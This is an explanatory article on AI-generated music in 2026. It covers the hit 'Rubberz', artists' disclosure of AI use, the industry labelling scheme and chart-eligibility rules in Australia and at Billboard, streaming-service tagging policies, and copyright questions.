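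Earlier cases may also have gone unnoticed. In NPR's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026), Alex Suskind, the news director of the music publication Pitchfork, called the use of AI among musicians "quite widespread". He cited Harvey Mason Jr., a songwriter and producer who heads the Recording Academy. Mason has described pop and R&B sessions where people used AI for anything from filling out drum loops to replicating whole pieces of music. Suskind added that many artists won't admit this on the record. If the sessions Mason described are typical, "Rubberz" is unlikely to be the first Hot 100 song to contain some generated audio.

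That leaves songs that a model made wholly or mostly. Several had already appeared on smaller charts:

- "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a German parody song, reached No. 48 in Germany in August 2024. Oltermann and Cole (2024), in *AI-generated parody song about immigrants storms into German Top 50*, suggested that this might be a first for a leading music market.
- "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's Country Digital Sales chart in 2025. Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, noted that this was less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100.
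- Xania Monet is an AI avatar whose creator, the songwriter Telisha Jones, used Suno. Futurism's *Secondhand Music* included her among the AI or AI-assisted artists who had appeared on Billboard's charts in four consecutive weeks, and reported label offers of up to $3 million.

A sales chart counts only purchases, and few people still buy downloads, so a small group of buyers can put a song at the top. The Hot 100 also counts streams and radio play across all genres. Reaching No. 58 there takes a much larger audience.

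The German song also shows how loosely people use the word "entirely". Oltermann and Cole wrote that AI had entirely generated its music, vocals and artwork, but they did not mention the lyrics. The Fader's "fully" is likewise accurate only on the first of the four accounts above. It would be safer to call "Rubberz" the first Hot 100 song with strong public evidence that a generator made much of the recording. Even that would be wrong if an earlier one had gone unnoticed, and the well-known detectors had missed this one.

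### Tyga's admission

Tyga released his 1980s-style album *$tarface* on 31 July. According to Suskind, Tyga had at first insisted that he and his collaborators made all of it themselves. Suskind placed the Vibe interview just before the album came out, but AfroTech's date of 6 August fits better with the comment that Fenix Flexin answered.

In the interview, Tyga said that AI had shaped some of the retro sound, including the synthesizers and a guitar solo, and that he had written the album and recorded all the vocals himself. His admission is more useful than Fenix Flexin's because he named particular parts. His account is still unverified, since Treblo's classifier can't identify which instruments on a track came from the app.

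Tyga explained his earlier silence by comparing himself to a magician. Complex's *Tyga Admits to Using AI on New Album* quotes him asking why people were "over-explaining" how they made good work. Suskind told NPR that musicians have long kept their methods to themselves and that Tyga's argument was "fairly defensible", but he thought Tyga was using it to excuse music he clearly hadn't put much effort into.

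The admission didn't protect the album from criticism. Pitchfork gave it 0.0, its first such score for a single artist's new album since 2006, according to NPR. Suskind, who doesn't work on the reviews, said the score was partly a statement about what the album represented. Soap Central's *Tyga defends use of AI on $tarface* reported that on 12 August the rapper and singer Doja Cat, who had recorded two hits with Tyga, insulted him on a livestream for making an AI album. Tyga later told TMZ that the album was "just an experiment" and had been fun. Other artists deciding that month whether to disclose AI use could see this response.

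### Is it like Auto-Tune?

Tyga told Vibe that AI was "no different than when Auto-Tune came out". Purps on the Beat had also compared AI to Auto-Tune, according to Stereogum, and said artists should treat it as a tool. TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* describes calls in the 1960s to ban the Mellotron, a keyboard that plays taped instruments, because people feared it would replace string players. Critics later mocked drum machines, and then Auto-Tune.

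But the two technologies do different jobs. A pitch corrector starts with a performance. It estimates the frequency of each sung note, *f*_in, and moves it to the nearest note of the scale. If all twelve notes of the octave are allowed, the strongest setting amounts to

*f*_out = 440 × 2^(*n*/12), with *n* = round(12 log₂(*f*_in / 440))

A singer who aims for the A at 440 Hz and hits 450 Hz is about 0.39 of a semitone sharp. The program rounds this to *n* = 0 and corrects the note to 440 Hz. The words, the timing and much of the character of the voice still come from the singer. Without singing, the program has no *f*_in to correct.

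A text-to-music generator needs only a request and some random noise. It generates the melody, arrangement and vocal sound, and can also write the lyrics. TechRadar therefore argues that generative AI is very different from the earlier tools, though it accepts that AI programs for mastering and stem separation are useful.

Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on what the musician used the model for. If Fenix Flexin had used a model only to clean up his own singing, Auto-Tune would be a good comparison. Tyga's guitar solo is closer to the work of a session guitarist, whom he would normally pay and often credit. For a lead vocal generated by a program, if that is what happened on "Rubberz", the nearest precedent is probably Milli Vanilli, the pop duo who lost a Grammy in 1990 because other people had sung on their record. The public objected because the duo had presented that singing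 as their own, not because of any new technology.

The rapper and producer will.i.am prefers to compare AI with sampling. VICE reports that in January 2026 he told CNBC to imagine a jazz musician in 1970 dismissing samplers as not real music, before hip-hop turned sampling into an art. Sampling resembles generation more than pitch correction does, because both make new records out of old ones. But a sample comes from a particular recording, whose owner can recognise the sample and ask for payment. A generator usually blends what it has learned from a huge number of recordings, and Treblo won't disclose which ones it used.

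Defector's critic agrees that AI is another tool in a long trend towards automated "perfection" and that the dispute resembles the one over Auto-Tune 20 years ago. But Auto-Tune's success does not show that AI will turn out as well, and he doubts that AI will get its own T-Pain, the singer who pushed Auto-Tune far beyond its intended use and made it expressive.

### What artists owe their listeners

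Medasin told WIRED that AI music isn't to his taste but that he could accept it if artists are honest about using AI and let listeners choose. He called it "unethical" to deceive people about this and profit from it. He also admitted that he had liked "Rubberz" when he first heard it and that it had stuck in his head for a month, so he wasn't arguing that the song was worthless.

Treblo's makers took a similar position on disclosure, writing in the blog post about their detector that "listeners should know what they're hearing". They also stand to benefit, because the label would advertise their app.

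Tyga's magician analogy justifies keeping quiet about how a song was made, but not denying it. An audience at a magic show knows there is a trick and has agreed not to be told how it works. When listeners asked Fenix Flexin directly in June, he answered "No sirrrrrrr". If he had declined to discuss his methods, as many musicians do, Medasin would have had much less to expose.

Many fans didn't care. WIRED found commenters under Medasin's first video who liked the song anyway, thought AI was the future, or accused him of being jealous that Fenix Flexin had thought of it first. They have a point, since the recording sounds the same whoever or whatever made it. But a label would do them no harm, and listeners who do mind need one to act on that preference.

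Collaborators have a stake in disclosure too. The Fader reports that an anonymous producer is suing Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, for $220,000 over unpaid work on two albums. The producer allegedly created more than 13 AI voice models and over 400 vocal generations. Ye's team had previously said that one of the albums, *Bully*, would not feature AI. If the lawsuit's allegations are true, the producer did a good deal of work on AI vocals that the public was told did not exist.

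Business pressure mostly pushes artists towards using AI. If Empire's chief executive, Ghazi Shami, is right that avoiding AI is a severe disadvantage, and artists who disclose it get the kind of reviews Tyga got, many will want to use it without saying so. Voluntary disclosure would then mainly hurt the artists who disclose, which is a reason for platforms or charts to apply one rule to everybody.

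A label could also ask artists for proof of human work instead of an admission about AI. Will.i.am, who defends AI but complains that people use it lazily, has suggested something similar, a "proof of life" that would help prove human authorship and restore the value of human effort, according to *Will.I.am Says ‘AI Is Not Doing Imagination Yet’*. This would suit musicians who keep their session files. It would be harder on amateurs and anyone who has lost files, and an artist who learned a generated song and performed it could still pass.

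Defector's critic thinks AI made an already formulaic kind of pop more uniform, and that its success is leading people to copy it. Disclosure would not fix either problem. His example is "Hollywood", from the rapper Future's latest album, which sounded to him like an AI-free imitation of "Rubberz". The resemblance is his own judgment, and Future could have had the same 1980s records in mind. The critic also believes that artists who admit using AI help to make it normal, so disclosure could lead to more of the music he dislikes.

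Doubts about what is real in music also go beyond AI. Powers (2026), in *Very chaotic, not at all good*, called "Is it real?" the most pressing question in music that year and one that feels impossible to answer adequately. Her examples include arguments about Paula Abdul's singing, which a label covering only AI would not settle.

### What listeners want and what a label does

Fans who comment under a viral video are a poor sample of the public, so a survey of randomly chosen adults would be a better guide to whether an AI label would put off more people than it attracted.

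However, people may not behave the way their survey answers suggest. Someone asked about AI music in general has to imagine an example, perhaps a mass of anonymous tracks. Fans of "Rubberz" already liked its chorus. The song collected tens of millions of streams while people were openly accusing its singer of using AI, so suspicion alone didn't stop it from becoming a hit. The suspicion may even have helped, since some people presumably played the song to judge for themselves.

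Nor can one measure the effect of a label by asking people whether a song sounds like AI and then comparing how much they like it. Listeners may guess "AI" because they dislike a song. A better experiment would play everyone the same recording and tell a randomly chosen half that a model had made it. Any difference in average ratings beyond chance would then come from the label. The number of listeners needed in each group is roughly

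*N* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the spread of the ratings and *δ* is the smallest difference worth finding. The two constants give the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With ratings out of 10, a spread of 2 points and a difference of half a point, *N* is about 250.

For "Rubberz", a useful third group would be listeners told that a person sang over a generated instrumental. If their ratings were close to those of listeners who thought the song was human, the rapper would have had little to lose by disclosing this in June, assuming it was true. If their ratings fell as far as those for a fully generated song, artists would have a reason to hide even modest uses of AI. Under a single "made with AI" label, Tyga's guitar solo would then be treated much like a song written and sung entirely by a program.

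## July to December 2026: chart rules and labels for AI music

The recording industry had drafted its main rules on AI songs before Medasin posted his video on 30 July, so "Rubberz" did not prompt them. Chart bodies had faced the problem since at least January 2026, when IFPI Sweden, the Swedish group of the industry's international trade body, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" from Sverigetopplistan, the national chart. It judged the song, by an AI artist called Jacub, to be mainly AI-generated. In Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), the former composer Steve Canfield observes that Jacub's team replied that human songwriters and producers had made the song in a "human-driven creative process", and did not argue about the recording.

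Both sides could have been right, because people can write a song and have a model perform it. The rules that followed in July mostly concern the performance.

### The two labels of 10 July

On 10 July eight organizations announced a voluntary scheme for labelling individual tracks. The eight included IFPI, its American counterpart the RIAA, the Recording Academy (which runs the Grammys) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. A capital "AI" marks AI-generated recordings, and a lower-case "ai" marks AI-assisted ones. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares the labels to the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics.

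A recording counts as AI-generated if a model produced all of its creative elements or "the primary portion" of them. The announcement *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI in Sound*, as published by the independent labels' network WIN, gives three examples, any one of which is enough: a generated lead vocal, a generated key instrumental performance, or music made entirely from a prompt. The AI-assisted label requires that people performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments, and that a model supplied some other expressive part.

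Having two labels partly solves the problem of a single "made with AI" mark. But according to IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI in sound* (2026), the scheme does not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". A song written entirely by AI would therefore need no label if a singer and live band recorded it.

Artists have some commercial reason to avoid the labels. Canfield cites a July study by the data company Luminate in which 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested.

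### The chart principles of 29 and 30 July

Eleven record companies proposed chart rules on 29 July, the day before the video. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules for* lists the three majors (Sony, Universal and Warner), Believe, BMG, Concord, Dirty Hit, Glassnote, HYBE, Mom+Pop and Partisan. Empire, which released "Rubberz", was not among them.

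IFPI (2026) adopted the principles on 30 July. It gives three core tests for a recording made with generative AI:

- The AI service is properly authorised and lawful.
- The track is substantially human made.
- The track raises no concerns about stream or chart manipulation.

The full text adds that the recording must comply with the law and the AI service's terms, and carry any AI notice that the law or industry standards require. A chart should leave a recording out if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of these conditions. This is a low bar, because a compiler needs only grounds for thinking that a model sang the lead, not proof.

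The companies that wrote the authorisation test have a commercial interest in it. They own many of the recordings an AI developer would need to license, and they gain if only licensed services can produce hits. Musicians whose work developers used without permission still have a fair complaint. Universal and Sony are suing the generator Suno, while Warner settled with it in November 2025 and became its partner. Udio has licences from Universal and Warner but not from Sony. The principles don't specify how many rights holders must agree before a service counts as authorised, so it is unclear whether Suno, with a licence from one major label, would pass.

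IFPI immediately applied the principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa, South Africa and Southeast Asia. It was working with national groups on 24 more charts, including those of Germany, France, South Korea and Australia. Neither list contains an American or British chart, so the principles did not cover the Hot 100, where "Rubberz" was a hit.

### Australia's rule

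On 25 August the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) announced how it would apply the principles. Wholly AI-generated tracks would be ineligible from the chart dated 31 August, which was published on 28 August (ARIA, 2026). ARIA's code of practice also excludes recordings in which AI generated the primary portion of the creative elements (ARIA, 2026).

The association relies mainly on what record companies tell it. Everyone who submits a release must now declare any use of generative AI (ARIA, 2026). If someone raises a credible concern, staff ask the rights holder for evidence before deciding. The rights holder can appeal to a committee and then to the board. ARIA can remove a song from past charts and ask for the return of a No. 1 award.

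Using AI for mastering, stem separation, reverb or short background samples doesn't count against a track. AI backing vocals are also acceptable under a human lead. A track with a generated lead vocal is not acceptable, even if humans mix and edit it.

A dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz prompted this rule. It topped Australia's radio airplay chart for four weeks and drew more than 38 million Spotify streams, according to TechSpot's *AI music can no longer chart in Australia, unless a human actually* (2026). Fawaz later updated the credits to disclose generated vocals and drums. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework, with ‘AI Generated’ labels reaching CONNECT* reports ARIA's view that the track did not meet the new requirements, "based on information provided by the artist". ARIA thus relied on Fawaz's own disclosure,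 and a system that depends on declarations will catch musicians who disclose their AI use before those who don't, unless a detector or someone like Medasin identifies the others.

ARIA did not adopt the authorisation test. TechSpot listed it among the Australian conditions, but ARIA said in its own answers, still online in early December, that licensing was developing too quickly to apply the test yet. The code could still lead to the same result, because ARIA can exclude a title if it reasonably considers that the title's creation "may breach any law". A court ruling against a generator could therefore affect songs made with it. ARIA can also exclude a title for ignoring industry labelling standards, which gives the voluntary July labels some force in Australia.

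One objection to the AI rule is that a chart should count what people play. The stated purpose of ARIA's code is to report music consumption accurately, and a chart that leaves out a popular song is less accurate. ARIA answers that popularity still decides the positions among eligible recordings. Charts have also long had exclusions. For example, when a fan buys four copies of an album at once, ARIA tries to count only one sale. But that rule removes purchases that exaggerate a record's audience, while the AI rule can remove a real audience. The AI rule is easier to defend as a decision about what the chart should honour than as a way to make it more accurate.

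### Billboard and the Hot 100

On 25 August, Billboard promised to identify songs that use AI on its charts and in its coverage. Music Business Worldwide notes that Billboard committed to labelling these songs but did not set an eligibility rule like Australia's. Under Billboard's policy, an AI-generated song could carry a label and keep its chart position.

Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) describes the new tools as helping to enforce Billboard's "existing rules". One such rule concerns copyright. Complex reports that Billboard reserved the right to leave out songs in active infringement disputes that might lead streaming services to delete them. Billboard cited such a dispute, not the use of AI, when it withheld Haven's "I Run" from the Hot 100 in November 2025, after rights holders had sent dozens of takedown notices. None of the August coverage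 of "Rubberz" mentions takedown notices.

According to VICE, Billboard looked for AI acts on its charts in 2025 by checking songs against the results of Deezer's detector, and some artists disclosed AI use in their streaming profiles. Deezer's result for "Rubberz" is not public. WIRED wrote that none of the well-known detectors had flagged the song. If that included Deezer's, the song would have passed Billboard's usual check. From early August, Billboard could also have considered the result from Treblo's classifier and the rapper's reply.

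Nothing in the August coverage indicates that Billboard removed or relabelled the song. On 25 August Stereogum still cited it as an AI-generated record that had reached the Hot 100, and on 30 November a Chinese news portal still called it a charting song. Neither remark rules out an unannounced correction.

Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, is building another check that first picks out songs likely to be AI-made and then confirms them by matching audio signatures (Luminate, 2026). Its "AI Generated" label is narrower than the July industry scheme's because it covers only fully AI-created tracks. A song with a human lead over a generated instrumental would count as AI-generated under the July scheme but not under Luminate's. Customers could not yet see Luminate's labels in August, and the company did not say whether they would affect chart eligibility.

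In a Bloomberg Opinion column, the journalist Peter A. Berry suggested that Billboard go further and create a separate chart for AI music, and argued that it should have no misgivings about excluding AI music from its other charts. Either policy would require Billboard to decide which songs count as AI music, and its usual detector may have missed "Rubberz".

### "Rubberz" under the three tests

No chart body is known to have ruled on the song, so what follows is an analysis of how the tests might apply. ARIA does not publish a list of the recordings it excludes, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

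**An authorised and lawful service.** The rapper has not named the app, but Treblo's classifier and its co-founder's statement both suggest it was Treblo. Whether Treblo has licences for its training music is unknown, because the company won't disclose what it used. That alone is no reason to think the service is unauthorised, but the co-founder said in January that the songs were probably the same ones competitors used, and record companies have sued the two best-known competitors for training on those songs. The law is also in dispute, and Universal and Sony's case against Suno was still active in the summer. A cautious compiler would probably ask Treblo for evidence of its licences and leave the song out if none arrived. Treblo's terms are less of a problem, as it reportedly lets users release its songs commercially.

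Whether "Rubberz" counts as substantially human made is clearer under the July definitions, which ARIA uses, than the argument over the rapper's voice would suggest. The table applies these definitions to the four accounts of how people and the app may have divided the work.

| Account | Label | Result under ARIA's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The app generated the whole recording | AI-generated | Ineligible |
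| The app generated the recording, and he layered his voice into it | AI-generated | Ineligible |
| The app generated the instrumental, and he sang the lead | AI-generated | Ineligible |
| The app generated a draft, and people recorded it all again | None required | Probably eligible |

The third account best fits the rapper's August reply, but it would still make the song ineligible, because an AI-generated key instrumental is enough to disqualify it. Even if he proved that he sang every word, he would also need to show that people performed the main instruments. The obvious evidence would be Purps on the Beat's original session. The song would be eligible under the fourth account, but that account is the hardest to reconcile with the top grade from Treblo's classifier.

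If Purps had replaced the generated drums, bass and main synthesizer and kept only a background part, the record could count as AI-assisted. The classifier can't rule this out because it gives one result for a whole file. Even so, that result and the rapper's concession together would probably meet the "reason to believe" standard.

On the public evidence, "Rubberz" passes the test of no stream manipulation, though only the streaming services can check the underlying accounts. Medasin did not allege that anyone had bought streams, and the coverage of the song contains no evidence of it. Deezer reports that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025. Such tracks account for only 1% to 3% of all its streams, so at that rate genuine plays of them would be less than half a percent of listening. But those figures cover vast numbers of obscure uploads, while "Rubberz"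 had a known artist, a label and a publicist. It also topped Shazam's global chart, which suggests that many people were hearing it in public and wanted to know what it was.

The further criterion on labelling could also cause trouble. Empire released the song five weeks before the industry announced its labels, so it could not have used them then. It could have added a notice later, as Fawaz did with his credits, but the August reports don't mention one.

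"Rubberz" might fail the first test, would probably fail the second and would probably pass the third. ARIA's criteria apply only to charts dated 31 August or later, and the song had been out for nearly three months by then.

### What streaming services tell listeners

Streaming services can act on a song regardless of what the charts decide. Barnett (2026) points out in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that they still carry and profit from the tracks Australia excluded from its charts. Their policies differ mainly in whether they look for AI music themselves or wait for someone to declare it.

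| Service | Who identifies the music | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Labels and distributors | Tags for the track, composition, artwork and video |
| Deezer | Deezer's detector | A public tag, and no royalties for fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | Tidal | A tag and no royalties for fully AI-generated tracks |
| Qobuz | Qobuz's detector | A tag, and removal for impersonation or manipulation |
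| Spotify | Artists, through a label or distributor | A note in the song credits |

Apple's system, introduced in March, is the broadest. MusicRadar explains that the track tag is for recordings in which AI generated a material portion, and that the composition tag includes lyrics. If an app wrote the lyrics of "Rubberz", Apple's tags could record that even if people performed everything. But Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reports that Apple lets the companies that deliver the music decide what qualifies. For "Rubberz", Empire or its distributor would decide.

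In August, Apple announced plans to put "Made With AI" labels on songs later in the year and to require record labels and distributors to supply the information for them, according to Ross (2026) in *Apple Music to introduce tag for AI-generated tracks*.

Deezer detects AI music automatically, so it doesn't have to rely on labels to be honest. It has tagged AI music since June 2025. Streaming services want automatic methods because of the volume of uploads. On Deezer, fully AI-generated uploads rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to nearly 90,000 a day in June 2026, when they made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Automatic detection is weaker on music from unfamiliar generators such as Treblo.

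Tidal's penalty is the harshest of the five, but it applies only to tracks that Tidal identifies as fully AI-generated. A human lead vocal could therefore make "Rubberz" eligible for payment from Tidal, but it would not change the song's status under the Australian rule.

Spotify has moved more slowly on individual songs. It said in 2025 that it would support an industry standard for AI credits, and it began testing the credits in April 2026, but only for artists who choose to disclose. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In to*, published in the summer, looked at dozens of tracks and found no AI disclosures. Outsiders have built databases of suspected AI artists, and the founder of one admitted that false positives were "going to happen".

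*Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reported on 11 August that Spotify would soon add an "AI Personas" label to profiles created with AI. Spotify planned to start in mid-September and to keep those artists out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. The policy would suit a case like Jacub's but would not cover Fenix Flexin, a real person with a ten-year career, however much of "Rubberz" a model made. Spotify listeners would learn about any AI use in the song only if he or his record label disclosed it in the credits.

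### Copyright and royalty registration

US copyright law protects only what people create. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its sole author. The same year, the US Copyright Office said that prompts alone generally don't make a user the author of the result. People keep the rights to lyrics they wrote or vocals they sang. So if Treblo generated the instrumental of "Rubberz", Empire might own the rapper's performance but have trouble stopping someone from copying the instrumental.

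Collecting societies have a similar rule. ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada collect money for songwriters and publishers when broadcasters, venues and streaming services play their songs. Canfield writes that all three have told members not to register fully AI-generated works but accept partly generated ones. A songwriter who wrote the words and had an app do everything else could therefore register the song and collect royalties, even though the recording would be labelled AI-generated and barred from the Australian charts.

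### Whether anyone can check who wrote a song

Canfield's main criticism is that nobody can verify whether a song is "substantially human made". A generated performance leaves traces in the sound, but "there is no spectral signature for a chord progression", and no laboratory test can tell whether a model or a person wrote a verse. Jacub's team defended their song on this ground, and Canfield expects that chart compilers will have to judge such claims case by case.

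The usual reply is that rules can start with what is detectable and expand later. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, argues that with reliable information from distributors, chart bodies would not have to search for AI songs after they had gone viral. He quotes the music lawyer Chris Castle, who sees the labels and chart rules together as the foundations of a system for governing recorded music. ARIA's definitions already reduce the problem, because a compiler can ask who sang the lead and played the main parts without deciding who thought of the tune.

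Detectability only partly explains where the line fell. The July labels and the Australian rule both depend on declarations, and a form can cover lyrics as easily as vocals, as Apple's already does. An artist could lie, but a saved prompt or careless screenshot can later expose the lie, and a chart body could then act on it. The harder problem is deciding how much AI help to count. A writer who asks a chatbot for one rhyme has used AI on the lyrics, and listeners would learn very little from a label that covered every such song.

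Leaving composition out also creates a way around the rules. If people replace the generated parts of a song, ARIA treats the result as a new recording, which can enter the chart without the old one's history. Fenix Flexin could hire a band, sing "Rubberz" again in his English accent and submit the new version. Under the definitions ARIA borrowed from the July labels, that version would probably qualify even if Treblo had written every word.
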